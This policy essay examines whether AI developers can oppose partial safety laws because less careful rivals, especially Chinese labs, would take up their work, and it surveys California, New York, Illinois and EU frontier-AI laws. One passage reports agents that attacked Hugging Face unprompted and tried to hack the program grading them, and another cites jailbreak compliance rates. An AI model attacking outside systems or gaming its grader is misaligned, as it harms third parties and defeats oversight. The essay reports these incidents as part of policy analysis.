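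The closest rivals are American. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage from Amodei's November 2026 essay in which he wrote that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He was explaining why he considered a six-week training delay substantial, so he had some reason to make the gaps sound small.

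Outside measurements roughly match his claim. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into a single capability index, found that Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months from 2023 to December 2025, with a range of 4 to 14. In a newer comparison, it found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as reported in Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), put the top Chinese model 2.7% behind the top American one.

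The gap looks much smaller as a percentage than in months, partly because models improve in jumps. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index when it came out on 20 April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level five months earlier. Three days after Kimi's release, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4, nearly 8 points higher, which is about as much as OpenAI had gained in the eight months since GPT-5. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level from how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. Most published figures measure the first, but displacement depends on the second, which is harder to estimate because it involves predicting future compute and talent.

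On any of these figures, a duty that delays a developer by a few days does not change the order of developers. A four-month delay could put one American company behind another, in which case *d* might well be close to 1. The same delay would use up perhaps half of the lead over China.

If a rule bound every developer except the Chinese ones, *d* would depend on how much extra work Chinese companies could do. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. If the American labs gave up a tenth of their work, Chinese labs would need about 2.6 times their current compute to take up all of it. ChinaTalk also doubts that the customers American labs lost would necessarily go to Chinese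 ones. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, notes that businesses have been slower to adopt Chinese open-weight models than closed frontier models.

However, companies outside China can supply the chips to run a Chinese model that anyone can download. The data behind Epoch AI's comparison include Chinese models hosted by Fireworks and Together, two American cloud companies. Customers could therefore switch to existing Chinese models faster than Chinese labs could take over the training of new ones.

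### How careful the rivals are

The most specific evidence that *k* is above 1 concerns Chinese developers. Anthropic reported that only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and that none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. It also cited a finding by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreaking technique (phrasing meant to get around a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for American reference models.

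Anthropic is an interested party. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* pointed out that the paper appeared during President Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating controls on chip exports. The government test is better evidence than the company's commentary, but dividing its 94 by 8 does not show that *k* is about 12. The test measured one safeguard against misuse, not how likely a developer is to lose control of its own systems. The harm a compliant model can do also depends on its capabilities, so a careless developer several months behind may be less dangerous than a careful one at the frontier. Open weights make a trailing developer more dangerous, because users can remove a model's safeguards and its developer cannot recall it.

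Even a *k* of 12 does not make every duty harmful. If Chinese developers took up a quarter of the lost work at 12 times the risk, *dk* would be 3. A duty that cut American developers' activity by 2% would then have to make their remaining work about 4% safer to keep total risk from rising. A duty that cut it by 30% would have to make the remaining work 86% safer, which would be hard for any rule to achieve.

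Evidence about American rivals is thinner. thezvi, a critic of Anthropic's strategy, doubted that anyone could write a requirement for risk reports that xAI or Meta would find very hard to game, and added that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could game it too. His view is an informed opinion about what companies might do rather than a measurement of risk. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an independent rating of how much developers disclose, offers little help in ranking them. Its average score fell from 58 to 40, according to a Fudan University commentary on the AI Index, but an average does not show which developers are more dangerous, and disclosure is only a proxy for care.

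American rivals have the capacity to take up a restrained firm's work, but there is little evidence that any of them is twice as risky as another. There is good evidence that Chinese rivals have weaker safeguards, but they are short of chips.

### When the leader slows, its imitators may slow too

The formula so far treats rivals' progress as independent of the restrained firm, which is doubtful when rivals learn from that firm. One way they learn is distillation, or training a model on a better model's outputs. ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", from cycling, because followers also buy training data more cheaply once it is a few months old, and pick up published research and leaked ideas.

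The Institute for Progress estimated that America's compute advantage should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation lets Chinese labs make up about 6.5 of those months. ChinaTalk's author infers that Chinese labs, now six or seven months behind, would be 13 or 14 months behind without American models to follow. If American companies held back new releases for six months, Chinese labs would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. If a 16-fold compute advantage produces a 13-month lead, each doubling adds about three and a quarter months, so halving the compute of every American lab would remove only a quarter of the lead.

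Followers also avoid much of the cost of finding out what works, because a competitor that learns which experiments succeeded can skip many of the ones that failed. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several labs also built reasoning models after OpenAI did. Epoch AI separately estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs for the models it released.

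If this is right, *d* has to be the work that followers take over from the leader minus the work they can no longer do because the leader has stopped showing them how, so it could be negative.

Some writers doubt that copying matters this much. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), written at the AI company Zyphra, argues that developers mostly use distilled data as a starting point and make their large gains later, through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. It also argues that Chinese labs distil because it is cheaper than paying experts to write training data, and that they could hire Chinese experts if they had to. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* examined what three Chinese developers had used Claude for and concluded that the effect of distillation was very mixed and hard to measure.

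If Chinese labs owe little to copying, they have stayed within about seven months of the frontier largely through their own work, on a sixteenth of the compute, and an American slowdown could shrink the US lead by almost a month for every month it lasted. If they owe a lot to copying, the lead should already be growing, because American companies have begun to block distillation. ChinaTalk reports Anthropic's claim that, on early evidence, its defences cut the data distillers harvest by 90–99%, although Anthropic expects attackers to find ways round them. *The Jensen Huang Panic*, an opinion column in the Hindustan Times, cites a Reuters report that controls on chips and distillation slowed Chinese progress within weeks. This evidence is second-hand and covers a short period, but if it holds up, American developers would have more time to spend on safety before a Chinese rival caught up.

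Coding may be an exception. A developer can hide a model's reasoning, but users still see the code it writes and the actions it takes, and they can test the code. ChinaTalk finds that Chinese labs appear to have drawn most on American work in coding, where they are also closest to the United States. Displacement would also matter a great deal in coding, since AI that writes software well can help build its successors.

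### Whether the restrained firm is the careful one

Some of the danger exists whether or not any work moves to a rival. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes a swarm of OpenAI's agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, unprompted and also tried to hack the program grading them. He writes that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that a more capable swarm with the same faults could have caused catastrophic damage. In the displacement argument, these are the careful companies. For a duty that would stop such incidents, *s* could be large.

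A developer could answer that publishing a safety policy does not contain an agent, and that a rival would run similar agents with weaker controls. The first point is fair, and *s* is the hardest of the four quantities to estimate, because it requires knowing how likely a catastrophe was before and after the duty. But a duty that achieves little usually imposes little burden, and the table shows that a duty with a small burden does not have to achieve much. The second point depends on *k*, which each developer is badly placed to judge.

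In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley described how Anthropic's leaders might reason. Suppose they think things have about an 80% chance of going right if their company builds advanced AI quickly, and a 60% chance if anyone else does. Stopping alone would then make a good outcome less likely. The chances of failure are 20% and 40%, so *k* is 2, as in the worked cases above. The figures are RogerDearnaley's guesses, but any developer that trusts itself more than its rivals could reason the same way.

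Developers who each think their rivals are riskier cannot all be right. If firms A and B each estimate that the other is twice as risky as itself, at least one has overstated its rival's risk by a factor of two or more, because correct estimates would be reciprocals and multiply to 1, while these multiply to 4. Each would still in good faith oppose a rule that bound it alone. The obvious remedy is for someone other than the developers to estimate the risks. The government test of DeepSeek is a narrow example.

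Amodei answers the charge that Anthropic simply trusts itself by saying that its example improves everyone else's conduct, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". He is describing his own company's influence, and he gives no figures. But if he is right, restraint lowers *k* for all the work that rivals do, including work they would have done anyway. If the case in which total risk rose to 1.16 also included three rivals who each already did 1 unit of work at risk 2, cutting the risk of that existing work by 5% would remove 0.3 of risk, nearly twice the 0.16 that displacement added.

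Amodei concedes that this influence is stronger for the leading company, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". In response, thezvi argues that Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence draws other companies into the same pursuit, which is a bad trade if even Anthropic's safety standards are inadequate. He also thinks the American lead over China is larger than Amodei allows. A developer that stays at the frontier to set an example therefore has to count the speed it adds to everyone else as part of the risk it creates. This added speed is missing from the displacement argument's comparison of a careful leader with the rivals who would replace it.

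## Which companies a rule reaches

Premise 3 is that a partial rule burdens the bound firm without lowering total risk. This is most plausible if a law made in California binds only Californian companies, but a government can also regulate what outsiders sell in its territory. California bans the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small pens, wherever the farm is, and in 2023 the US Supreme Court upheld that ban against a challenge by pork producers from other states. A legislature can regulate AI models in much the same way.

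### What a rule can attach to

A rule can depend on where a developer builds its models, where it offers them, or which country it belongs to. A developer can escape a rule based on where models are built by moving its engineers or data centres, and rivals already based elsewhere never have to follow it. A market-access rule binds anyone who sells or offers a product in a territory, so a developer can escape it only by giving up its customers there. The displacement argument best fits a rule that binds only domestic firms, because foreign companies can compete for those firms' customers at home without following it.

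Suppose, using invented numbers, that a duty costs a developer 10% of its sales wherever rivals are exempt, and nothing where they have to comply too. If a quarter of its sales are in the regulated territory, a rule on domestic firms costs it 10% of its total sales and a market-access rule costs it 7.5%. If rivals take up all the lost work and are twice as risky, then to avoid raising total risk, the duty has to make the developer's remaining work about 11% safer under the domestic rule and about 8% safer under the market-access rule.

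A market-access rule does more to prevent unfair competition than to reduce the danger. A model that nobody offers in California could still help someone start a pandemic that spreads there. So even with perfect compliance, a market-access rule binds only some developers if a serious competitor can do without the market.

### What the laws say

AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces the bill that Newsom vetoed. The bill defined a developer as whoever first trained a covered model, regardless of location. A model was covered if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations) and cost more than $100 million. Kwon warned that companies would leave California. Wiener replied that the bill applied to any developer doing business there, so moving their head offices would not exempt them.

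SB 53 dropped the cost test and kept the 10²⁶ threshold. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above that threshold, and a "large frontier developer" is one that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Large frontier developers have to publish a safety framework and follow it. Smaller frontier developers mainly have to publish a basic report on each new model and report serious incidents.

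SB 53 has no clause about location either, and lawyers differ somewhat on how far it reaches. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says the law may apply outside the state. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concludes more confidently that the California, New York and Illinois laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states. The more cautious reading seems better for California, because its courts presume that a state statute does not govern conduct outside the state unless the legislature clearly intended it to. That presumption should be less of an obstacle to a duty to publish a report on a model offered to Californians than to a duty about how a company in Texas trains it.

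The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state. Before deploying a frontier model there, a large developer must file a statement of who owns the company and pay a share of the regulator's costs. The Illinois General Assembly's SB 315 includes a similar filing requirement and takes its thresholds from California.

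The EU's AI Act is the broadest of the five. Article 2 applies it to anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk", and the provider of such a model must test it, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. That threshold is a tenth of the American one and applies regardless of the provider's revenue.

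The answers in this table assume a model above the relevant threshold.

| Law | Thresholds | American developer based elsewhere | Chinese company offering a service there | Chinese open-weight model downloaded there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost | Yes, if it did business in California | Yes, on the same condition | The developer, on the text; users only after very large modifications |
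| SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Probably, if it offers the model in California | Probably | The developer, arguably; not the user |
| RAISE | Same as SB 53 | Yes, if the model is available in New York | Yes | The developer, if posting the weights counts as deploying them in New York; not the user |
| SB 315 | Same as SB 53 | Yes, if it offers the model in Illinois | Yes | The developer, arguably; not the user |
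| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations for the systemic-risk duties | Yes, if it places the model on the EU market | Yes | The developer, if it offers the weights in the EU |

None of the five rules applies only to domestic firms. A developer that says any of them binds only American or only Californian companies misdescribes the text.

### Who falls below the thresholds

The thresholds leave out more rivals than the territorial clauses do. By a standard rule of thumb, training a language model takes six operations per active parameter for each token, or piece of text, it trains on. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for V3, released in December 2024. That gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the American threshold and a third of the European one. Chinese developers have trained larger models since, but they still have far less computing power than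 their American rivals. Crowell & Moring wrote in July 2026 that only a handful of models anywhere had passed 10²⁶ operations, and cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

A developer that trains efficiently, or learns from someone else's model, can therefore come within months of the frontier without any of the state laws applying to it. Before its final amendments, New York's RAISE Act partly addressed this by also covering models made by "knowledge distillation" from a frontier model, if the computing cost more than $5 million (DLA Piper, 2025). That clause could have applied to a Chinese developer that trained a smaller model on the outputs of an American one. New York dropped the clause when it rewrote the act to match California's. This made the states' laws more consistent, but it also left some of the rivals that American developers complain about uncovered.

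The revenue test creates another gap. All three state laws impose some duties on every frontier developer, but the clauses that set the main fines apply only to large ones. A start-up with $300 million in revenue that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on it, but would not face those fines for failing to do so. Chinese and American start-ups benefit in the same way, but a unit of Alibaba would not, because the revenue of affiliates counts.

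California's legislators knew that the thresholds might miss dangerous models. SB 53 says that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. It requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions every year from 2027. But according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators also narrowed the bill to meet opposition, including by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and excluding models below the compute threshold. Lower thresholds are far easier to obtain than a treaty with China, so a company that complains about rivals the rules don't bind could ask for them.

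### Weights that anyone can download

A regulator at least knows whom to ask for a report when a developer offers a model only through its own website, but once the developer publishes the weights, other people can run copies it no longer controls. The three state laws define deployment to include making a model available for others to copy or modify, so publishing weights counts as deployment. It is less certain whether a company in Hangzhou deploys a model in New York when someone in Buffalo downloads it. That may depend on whether the company advertises or deals with customers in the state.

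The laws cover little of what happens after a model is downloaded. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only host, license or build on other people's models are not frontier developers under New York's law. An American cloud company can therefore sell access to a Chinese model without taking on the duties of the developer that trained it. If that developer has no presence in the United States, a regulator may be unable to hold anyone to those duties.

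States have handled modified copies differently. SB 1047 required the original developer to take reasonable care that modified versions of its model did not pose an unreasonable risk of serious harm. Responsibility passed to the modifier only if the modification took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), the original company no longer counted as the developer once an unaffiliated person had made a modified version, and that person became a frontier developer only if they met the definition themselves. This is fairer to a developer that cannot supervise strangers, but if someone cheaply strips the safeguards from a large model, nobody may be responsible for the result.

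The EU's law comes nearer to closing this gap. Its recitals treat a direct download as one way of placing a model on the market. Open models are exempt from some paperwork unless they pose a systemic risk. If a developer clearly excludes the EU from the places where people may use its model, and another company sells a product there with the model built in, the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 give that company the duties of the model's provider. A European firm that brings in such a model has an address and a bank account, so a regulator can fine it. American states could likewise place duties on the cloud companies that host open models. That would cover most business use, but not someone running a private copy to design a weapon.

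### Whether a Chinese company would obey a state law

Lehane gave Newsom no evidence for his claim that Chinese companies were "unlikely to abide by US state laws". The claim is about enforceability, not the text of the laws. A company that cares only about money will obey if

*C* < *πF* + *βM*,

where *C* is the cost of complying, *F* is the fine, *π* is the chance that the state collects it, *M* is the value of the market, and *β* is the chance that disobedience costs the company that market.

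The fines are small. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, which an amendment reduced from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. New York and Illinois allow $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Illinois adds $1,000 for every day that a large developer fails to file its ownership statement, or $365,000 a year. Astral Codex Ten allowed $25 million a year for a large company's safety testing. If complying costs that much, New York would have to collect the maximum fine for nine violations to match it. SB 1047 had stronger penalties. The maximum started at 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or at least $10 million for the cheapest model it covered.

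That calculation also applies to American companies. Those that obey the state laws do so mostly for other reasons, such as customers who ask about safety and legislators who could pass something harsher. A Chinese company with American offices and paying American customers has some of the same reasons to comply. ByteDance, then the owner of TikTok, agreed to pay $92 million to settle privacy claims, including some under an Illinois law on biometric data, in a settlement that a federal judge approved in 2022. Private citizens brought that case, but under the new AI laws only state officials can seek fines for violating the safety duties, so a Chinese developer would face a lawsuit only if an attorney general thought one worth bringing.

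A company with no American assets has much less to fear. Courts do not usually collect another country's fines, and a Chinese court seems very unlikely to make an exception for California, so *π* is close to zero. The remaining deterrent is *β*, the threat of losing the market, but the penalty clauses of the state laws provide for monetary penalties, not orders to remove an app from stores or cut off a website. SB 1047 would have given California more leverage over foreign developers that rent American chips by requiring operators of large computing clusters to identify customers buying enough capacity to train a covered model, and to be able to shut those customers down.

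Privacy regulators have tried to enforce national law against a Chinese AI company. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what it did with users' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores the next day. DeepSeek answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority then ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. South Korea's regulator announced a suspension of new downloads of the app the following month. DeepSeek cooperated with that regulator and revised its privacy policy, and downloads resumed in April. People in both countries could download the model's weights throughout.

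These cases involved national authorities and privacy law, which is much older than AI safety law, so they are only a rough guide to what California would do. They suggest that Lehane's claim is too general. It is plausible for a company that gives its weights away and has no staff or money in the United States, but doubtful for one that wants American subscribers. It does not apply to a developer whose models fall below the thresholds, because that developer has no duties under the law.

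The claim also undermines Lehane's proposal to let developers satisfy California's law by signing the EU's code of practice, which OpenAI intended to sign. A Chinese company that ignored California's law might well ignore the EU's rules too, as DeepSeek's reply to the Italian regulator suggests. If the existence of Chinese rivals that a rule doesn't bind were enough reason to reject it, that would count against the EU's rules as well, though the two cases aren't identical because the EU is a larger market with larger fines.

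### Europe's rule for all sellers

Europe's AI law is the main test of how developers respond to a rule that binds every seller. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand information about a model and order the provider to restrict or withdraw it, so *β* is well above zero for any company that offers its own service in Europe.

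Developers tried to narrow the law before it passed. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials not to treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk. A few weeks earlier, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the company would try to comply but might stop operating in Europe if it could not. He then said it had no plans to leave. The draft already applied to foreign sellers, so these objections were about the duties it imposed, not about unequal coverage within Europe.

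The code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral all signed. Google signed but warned that parts of the code might slow approvals, expose trade secrets or depart from European copyright law.

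xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It called other parts harmful to innovation and said that the copyright provisions went too far. Meta refused altogether. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. He added that it would hold back the development of frontier models in Europe. Neither company's stated case rested on Chinese rivals escaping the rules. When the Commission published the signatories in August 2025, no Chinese developer was among them, although Chinese companies were offering models that Europeans could use or download.

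This record only modestly supports the collective-action defence. Most of the leading American developers accepted a detailed safety code that their Chinese rivals had not signed, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they must refuse any rule until it binds everyone. But signing added little burden, because the Act applied to them whether or not they signed, and the code made compliance easier to prove. Their signing shows that they preferred a clear way to comply over an unclear one, but it is little evidence of whether they would have voted for the Act.

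Since the Commission gained its enforcement powers, some developers have asked for a larger part in writing the standards. Borak (2026), in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*, reported in September that Google DeepMind and Anthropic wanted cybersecurity risks to be handled through fast-changing industry practice, developed alongside government oversight. The two companies argued that this could still prevent a "race to the bottom". Such a standard could cover as many companies as one written in Brussels, but developers would have more say in how demanding the duties are, and companies that already meet their own standards have an obvious interest in that decision. In December 2026 the Commission had held its powers for only four months, too short a time to tell whether it would use them against a developer in China.

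### The California and Brussels effects

A market-access rule can change how companies behave outside the territory that made it. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect in *Trading Up* (1995). His leading example was car emissions. Congress let California set stricter limits than the rest of the country, and carmakers built cars to meet them because they needed Californian buyers. Congress later raised the national standard towards California's. German manufacturers that already fitted cleaner engines for the American market then had a reason to support stricter limits in Europe, where some of their competitors had not yet invested in them. A company that has paid to comply with a partial rule may want the rule extended to its rivals.

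The legal scholar Anu Bradford described the Brussels effect in a 2012 article and a later book. She distinguished companies that voluntarily follow European rules everywhere from governments that copy those rules into their own law. She argued that the effect requires a large market and a regulator with the expertise and power to enforce its rules and the willingness to set strict ones. The rules must also apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers, and companies must find it cheaper to follow one standard worldwide than to make a different product for each territory.

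Some safety duties for AI meet that last condition unusually well. A developer trains a frontier model once, at great expense, and sells the same model everywhere, so it cannot protect only the European copy of the weights from theft, or have auditors examine only the controls that protect people in Illinois. SB 315's annual audit is the clearest American example. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires one. But an audit for Illinois would examine the safety framework for models the developer also sells in every other state.

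American states already show both forms of the effect. New York and Illinois took their definitions and most of their duties from California, and Davis Wright Tremaine calls the result a de facto national standard, because developers will offer the same models nationwide. In May 2026 OpenAI published a governance framework designed to match all three states' laws, according to Crowell & Moring, who advise clients to run a single compliance programme for the three. European rules have also entered American bills. A separate Illinois bill would have let a developer with a suitable safety protocol satisfy one of the bill's requirements by agreeing to the safety rules adopted under Article 56 of the EU Act, which provides for the code of practice. So a single state's rule binds American companies much more evenly than it appears to on paper, which weakens the claim that work will simply move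 to another state.

The effect is weaker for duties that a company can confine to one place. A developer can add a warning label for European users only, or delay a European release while it sells elsewhere. Meta went further with Llama 4, a family of open-weight models from 2025. The licence withholds rights to the multimodal versions, which handle images as well as text, from people and companies based in the EU. People there can still obtain the files, but Meta can argue that it did not offer them. Excluding a region becomes more attractive as a rule becomes more expensive to follow, so the strict rules that would matter most for safety may spread less widely than light ones.

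Chinese developers also depend less on foreign customers than the German carmakers did, because they have a large market at home. Those that release open weights can also gain users abroad without selling them anything, whereas the carmakers had to ship each car through a port, where an official could turn it away.

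## How developers' positions on state laws changed

OpenAI and Anthropic came to support the frontier safety laws that states have passed since 2024, and in October 2026 both companies sent California their own proposals for stopping dangerous models. These laws reach foreign rivals no better than SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed, would have. A developer that opposed SB 1047 because it did not bind those rivals should therefore have opposed the later laws too.

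### The fight over SB 1047

Most of the industry's complaints about SB 1047 concerned its contents. Meta executive Rob Sherman wrote to Wiener in June 2024 that no benchmarks existed for the safety tests the bill called for, and that it put "unrealistic obligations" on open-source developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Meta also argued that developers would release less software openly if they feared liability for what others did with it, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Google claimed that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for developing AI. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and other business groups asked Newsom to veto the bill, objecting to unrealistic guarantees, liability regardless of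 fault, identity checks on customers and "kill switches".

Only Google's complaint was about California in particular. A federal law with the same liability and shutdown clauses would have been just as hard on a company that gives away its model weights.

Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor who co-founded the AI company Databricks, came closer to making the displacement argument. He predicted that if the bill passed, open models from overseas, probably from China, would overtake American ones within a year. But The Markup also reported that three of the six best open models were already Chinese. No American state regulated frontier models at the time, so Chinese developers had evidently become competitive without state laws restricting their American rivals.

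Elon Musk supported the bill, even though his company xAI also builds frontier models and faced the same rivals that the bill would not bind. He posted in August that it was a "tough call" but that California should probably pass the bill because of the risk to the public, Fortune (2024) reported.

OpenAI (2024) sent its opposition letter, signed by Kwon, on 21 August. Kwon wrote that frontier models needed federal regulation and left subjects such as biased hiring software, deepfakes and data centres to the states. He also listed three federal bills that OpenAI supported. He said one gave congressional backing to the government's AI Safety Institute, another widened access to computing for research, and the third paid for AI education. OpenAI was opposing a binding state rule while supporting federal bills that, as Kwon described them, would not have put a safety duty on any developer.

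The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, later said that OpenAI had objected to outside evaluations and incident reporting, but Kwon's letter contains no such objection. OpenAI therefore did not have to reverse a stated view of audits when it later supported them, though it did have to reverse Kwon's view that states should leave frontier safety to the federal government.

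Anthropic wrote two letters about SB 1047, and in neither did it mention China or argue that the bill would move work to less careful rivals. In July, Anthropic (2024) told a committee chair that it would support the bill only with amendments. It wanted the state to require each large developer to publish a safety plan of its own design, and to punish companies that lied about their plans. Apart from that, under this proposal, the state would hold a company responsible mainly after a catastrophe, if a poor plan had contributed to it. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so officials who prescribed them would probably choose badly. It also asked legislators to drop a proposed new agency and the customer checks for cloud companies, and to extend the deadline for reporting incidents from 72 hours to 15 days.

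Legislators accepted many of these changes. On the day of Kwon's letter, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It agreed that the federal government might in theory be best placed to handle such risks but doubted that Congress would act in time. It still worried about the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm had occurred. It added that more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years, once the industry knew more about what worked.

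The two companies took opposite positions on the same day, although they were based in the same city and competed with the same rivals, which were not bound. They disagreed mainly about whether California should act before Congress did.

### California's second attempt

The legislature tried again in 2025 with SB 53. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill "much narrower" than SB 1047 and its approach very light-touch. While legislators were considering it, Lehane (2025) sent Newsom the letter proposing that a developer could satisfy California's requirements by signing the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

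This was OpenAI's most direct complaint that Chinese companies would ignore a state law and benefit from it. But Lehane also wrote that the EU's code already created requirements similar to many that California was considering, and that OpenAI intended to sign it. If so, California's rules would have added little to OpenAI's burden and given Chinese companies little advantage. His strongest remaining complaint was about duplication. The federal half of the proposal went further than preventing duplication, because it would have let a developer replace the state's legal duties with a voluntary agreement, and Lehane did not specify what that agreement had to contain.

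Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September. It preferred a federal law but wrote that powerful AI would arrive whether or not one was in place. It praised the bill for requiring disclosure rather than imposing technical mandates, as SB 1047 had. The bill also closely resembled what Anthropic had requested in July 2024, including the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. In 2024 the company had also thought it important to back transparency with harder incentives, such as stronger liability for catastrophes, but its account of SB 53 mentions only penalties for breaking the bill's rules or a developer's own commitments.

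Anthropic used a collective-action argument to support SB 53, a bill that would bind only large developers. It wrote that without a law, developers might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete, whereas SB 53 would make disclosure compulsory for all the large ones. This argument works if a developer's most dangerous competition comes from other companies the law covers, and measurements of who is closest to the frontier suggest that it does. That December, Anthropic wrote that the law meant companies could not abandon their commitments "quietly" (Wu, 2025, *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law*). They could still abandon them openly, as Anthropic did two months later when it withdrew its promise to keep its own risks acceptable whatever its rivals did.

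Some people had told Amodei that state regulation could slow American AI and hand China the lead. In a statement Anthropic published in October 2025, he replied that the real risk to American leadership was "filling the PRC's data centers with US chips", rather than a single state law that applied only to the largest companies.

In terms of the displacement formula, Amodei argued that SB 53 reduces developers' activity (*x*) very little, while chip exports raise the share of any lost work that Chinese companies could take up (*d*). A developer that fears Chinese rivals can therefore accept the state law and lobby separately to limit what those rivals can do. The argument also serves Anthropic's interests, since export controls hold back its competitors while chipmakers lose the sales. However, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had given up significant revenue by refusing to serve firms under Chinese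 control. His argument applies to a law that binds only large companies and burdens them little, so it does not show that a more burdensome law would be harmless.

### New York and Illinois

The companies' own views of New York's RAISE Act are harder to establish, because trade groups did much of the lobbying and a trade group's letter is only weak evidence of what any one member thinks. The Future of Life Institute reported in 2025 that two groups with ties to both Google and Meta, Tech:NYC and the association that Schruers heads, asked Governor Kathy Hochul to veto the act. They warned that it could conflict with federal policy and further fragment the rules. These complaints would apply equally if every Chinese developer obeyed New York law.

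In Illinois, OpenAI first backed SB 3444, a different kind of bill. It would have required a public safety plan and, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*, let developers avoid liability if their models caused catastrophic harm. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was markedly weak and unlikely to pass. Lehane later said that OpenAI's blanket support for the bill had been an oversight and that the company had never supported the liability shield. If so, a company can endorse a bill without agreeing with its main provisions. Otherwise, OpenAI was willing to accept a partial rule that would have protected it from lawsuits.

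Illinois legislators announced SB 315 in May 2026. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reported that they modelled it on the New York and California laws, and that industry lobbyists had urged them to help create a "de facto" national standard. The bill added a requirement for annual independent audits. OpenAI endorsed it, and Anthropic claims to have been the first AI lab to do so. Both companies thus supported stricter rules than California's, although Illinois had no better means than California of enforcing its rules in China.

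### Reverse federalism

Nine days after the governor of Illinois signed SB 315, Lehane (2026) described OpenAI's new position, "reverse federalism", in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. States would pass matching laws until these amounted to a national standard, which Congress could then adopt. He named three core elements: published safety frameworks with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, thezvi explains that OpenAI also wants Congress to override state laws on frontier safety once it has adopted such a standard. OpenAI therefore has a reason to care what the state laws contain, because they may become the federal law.

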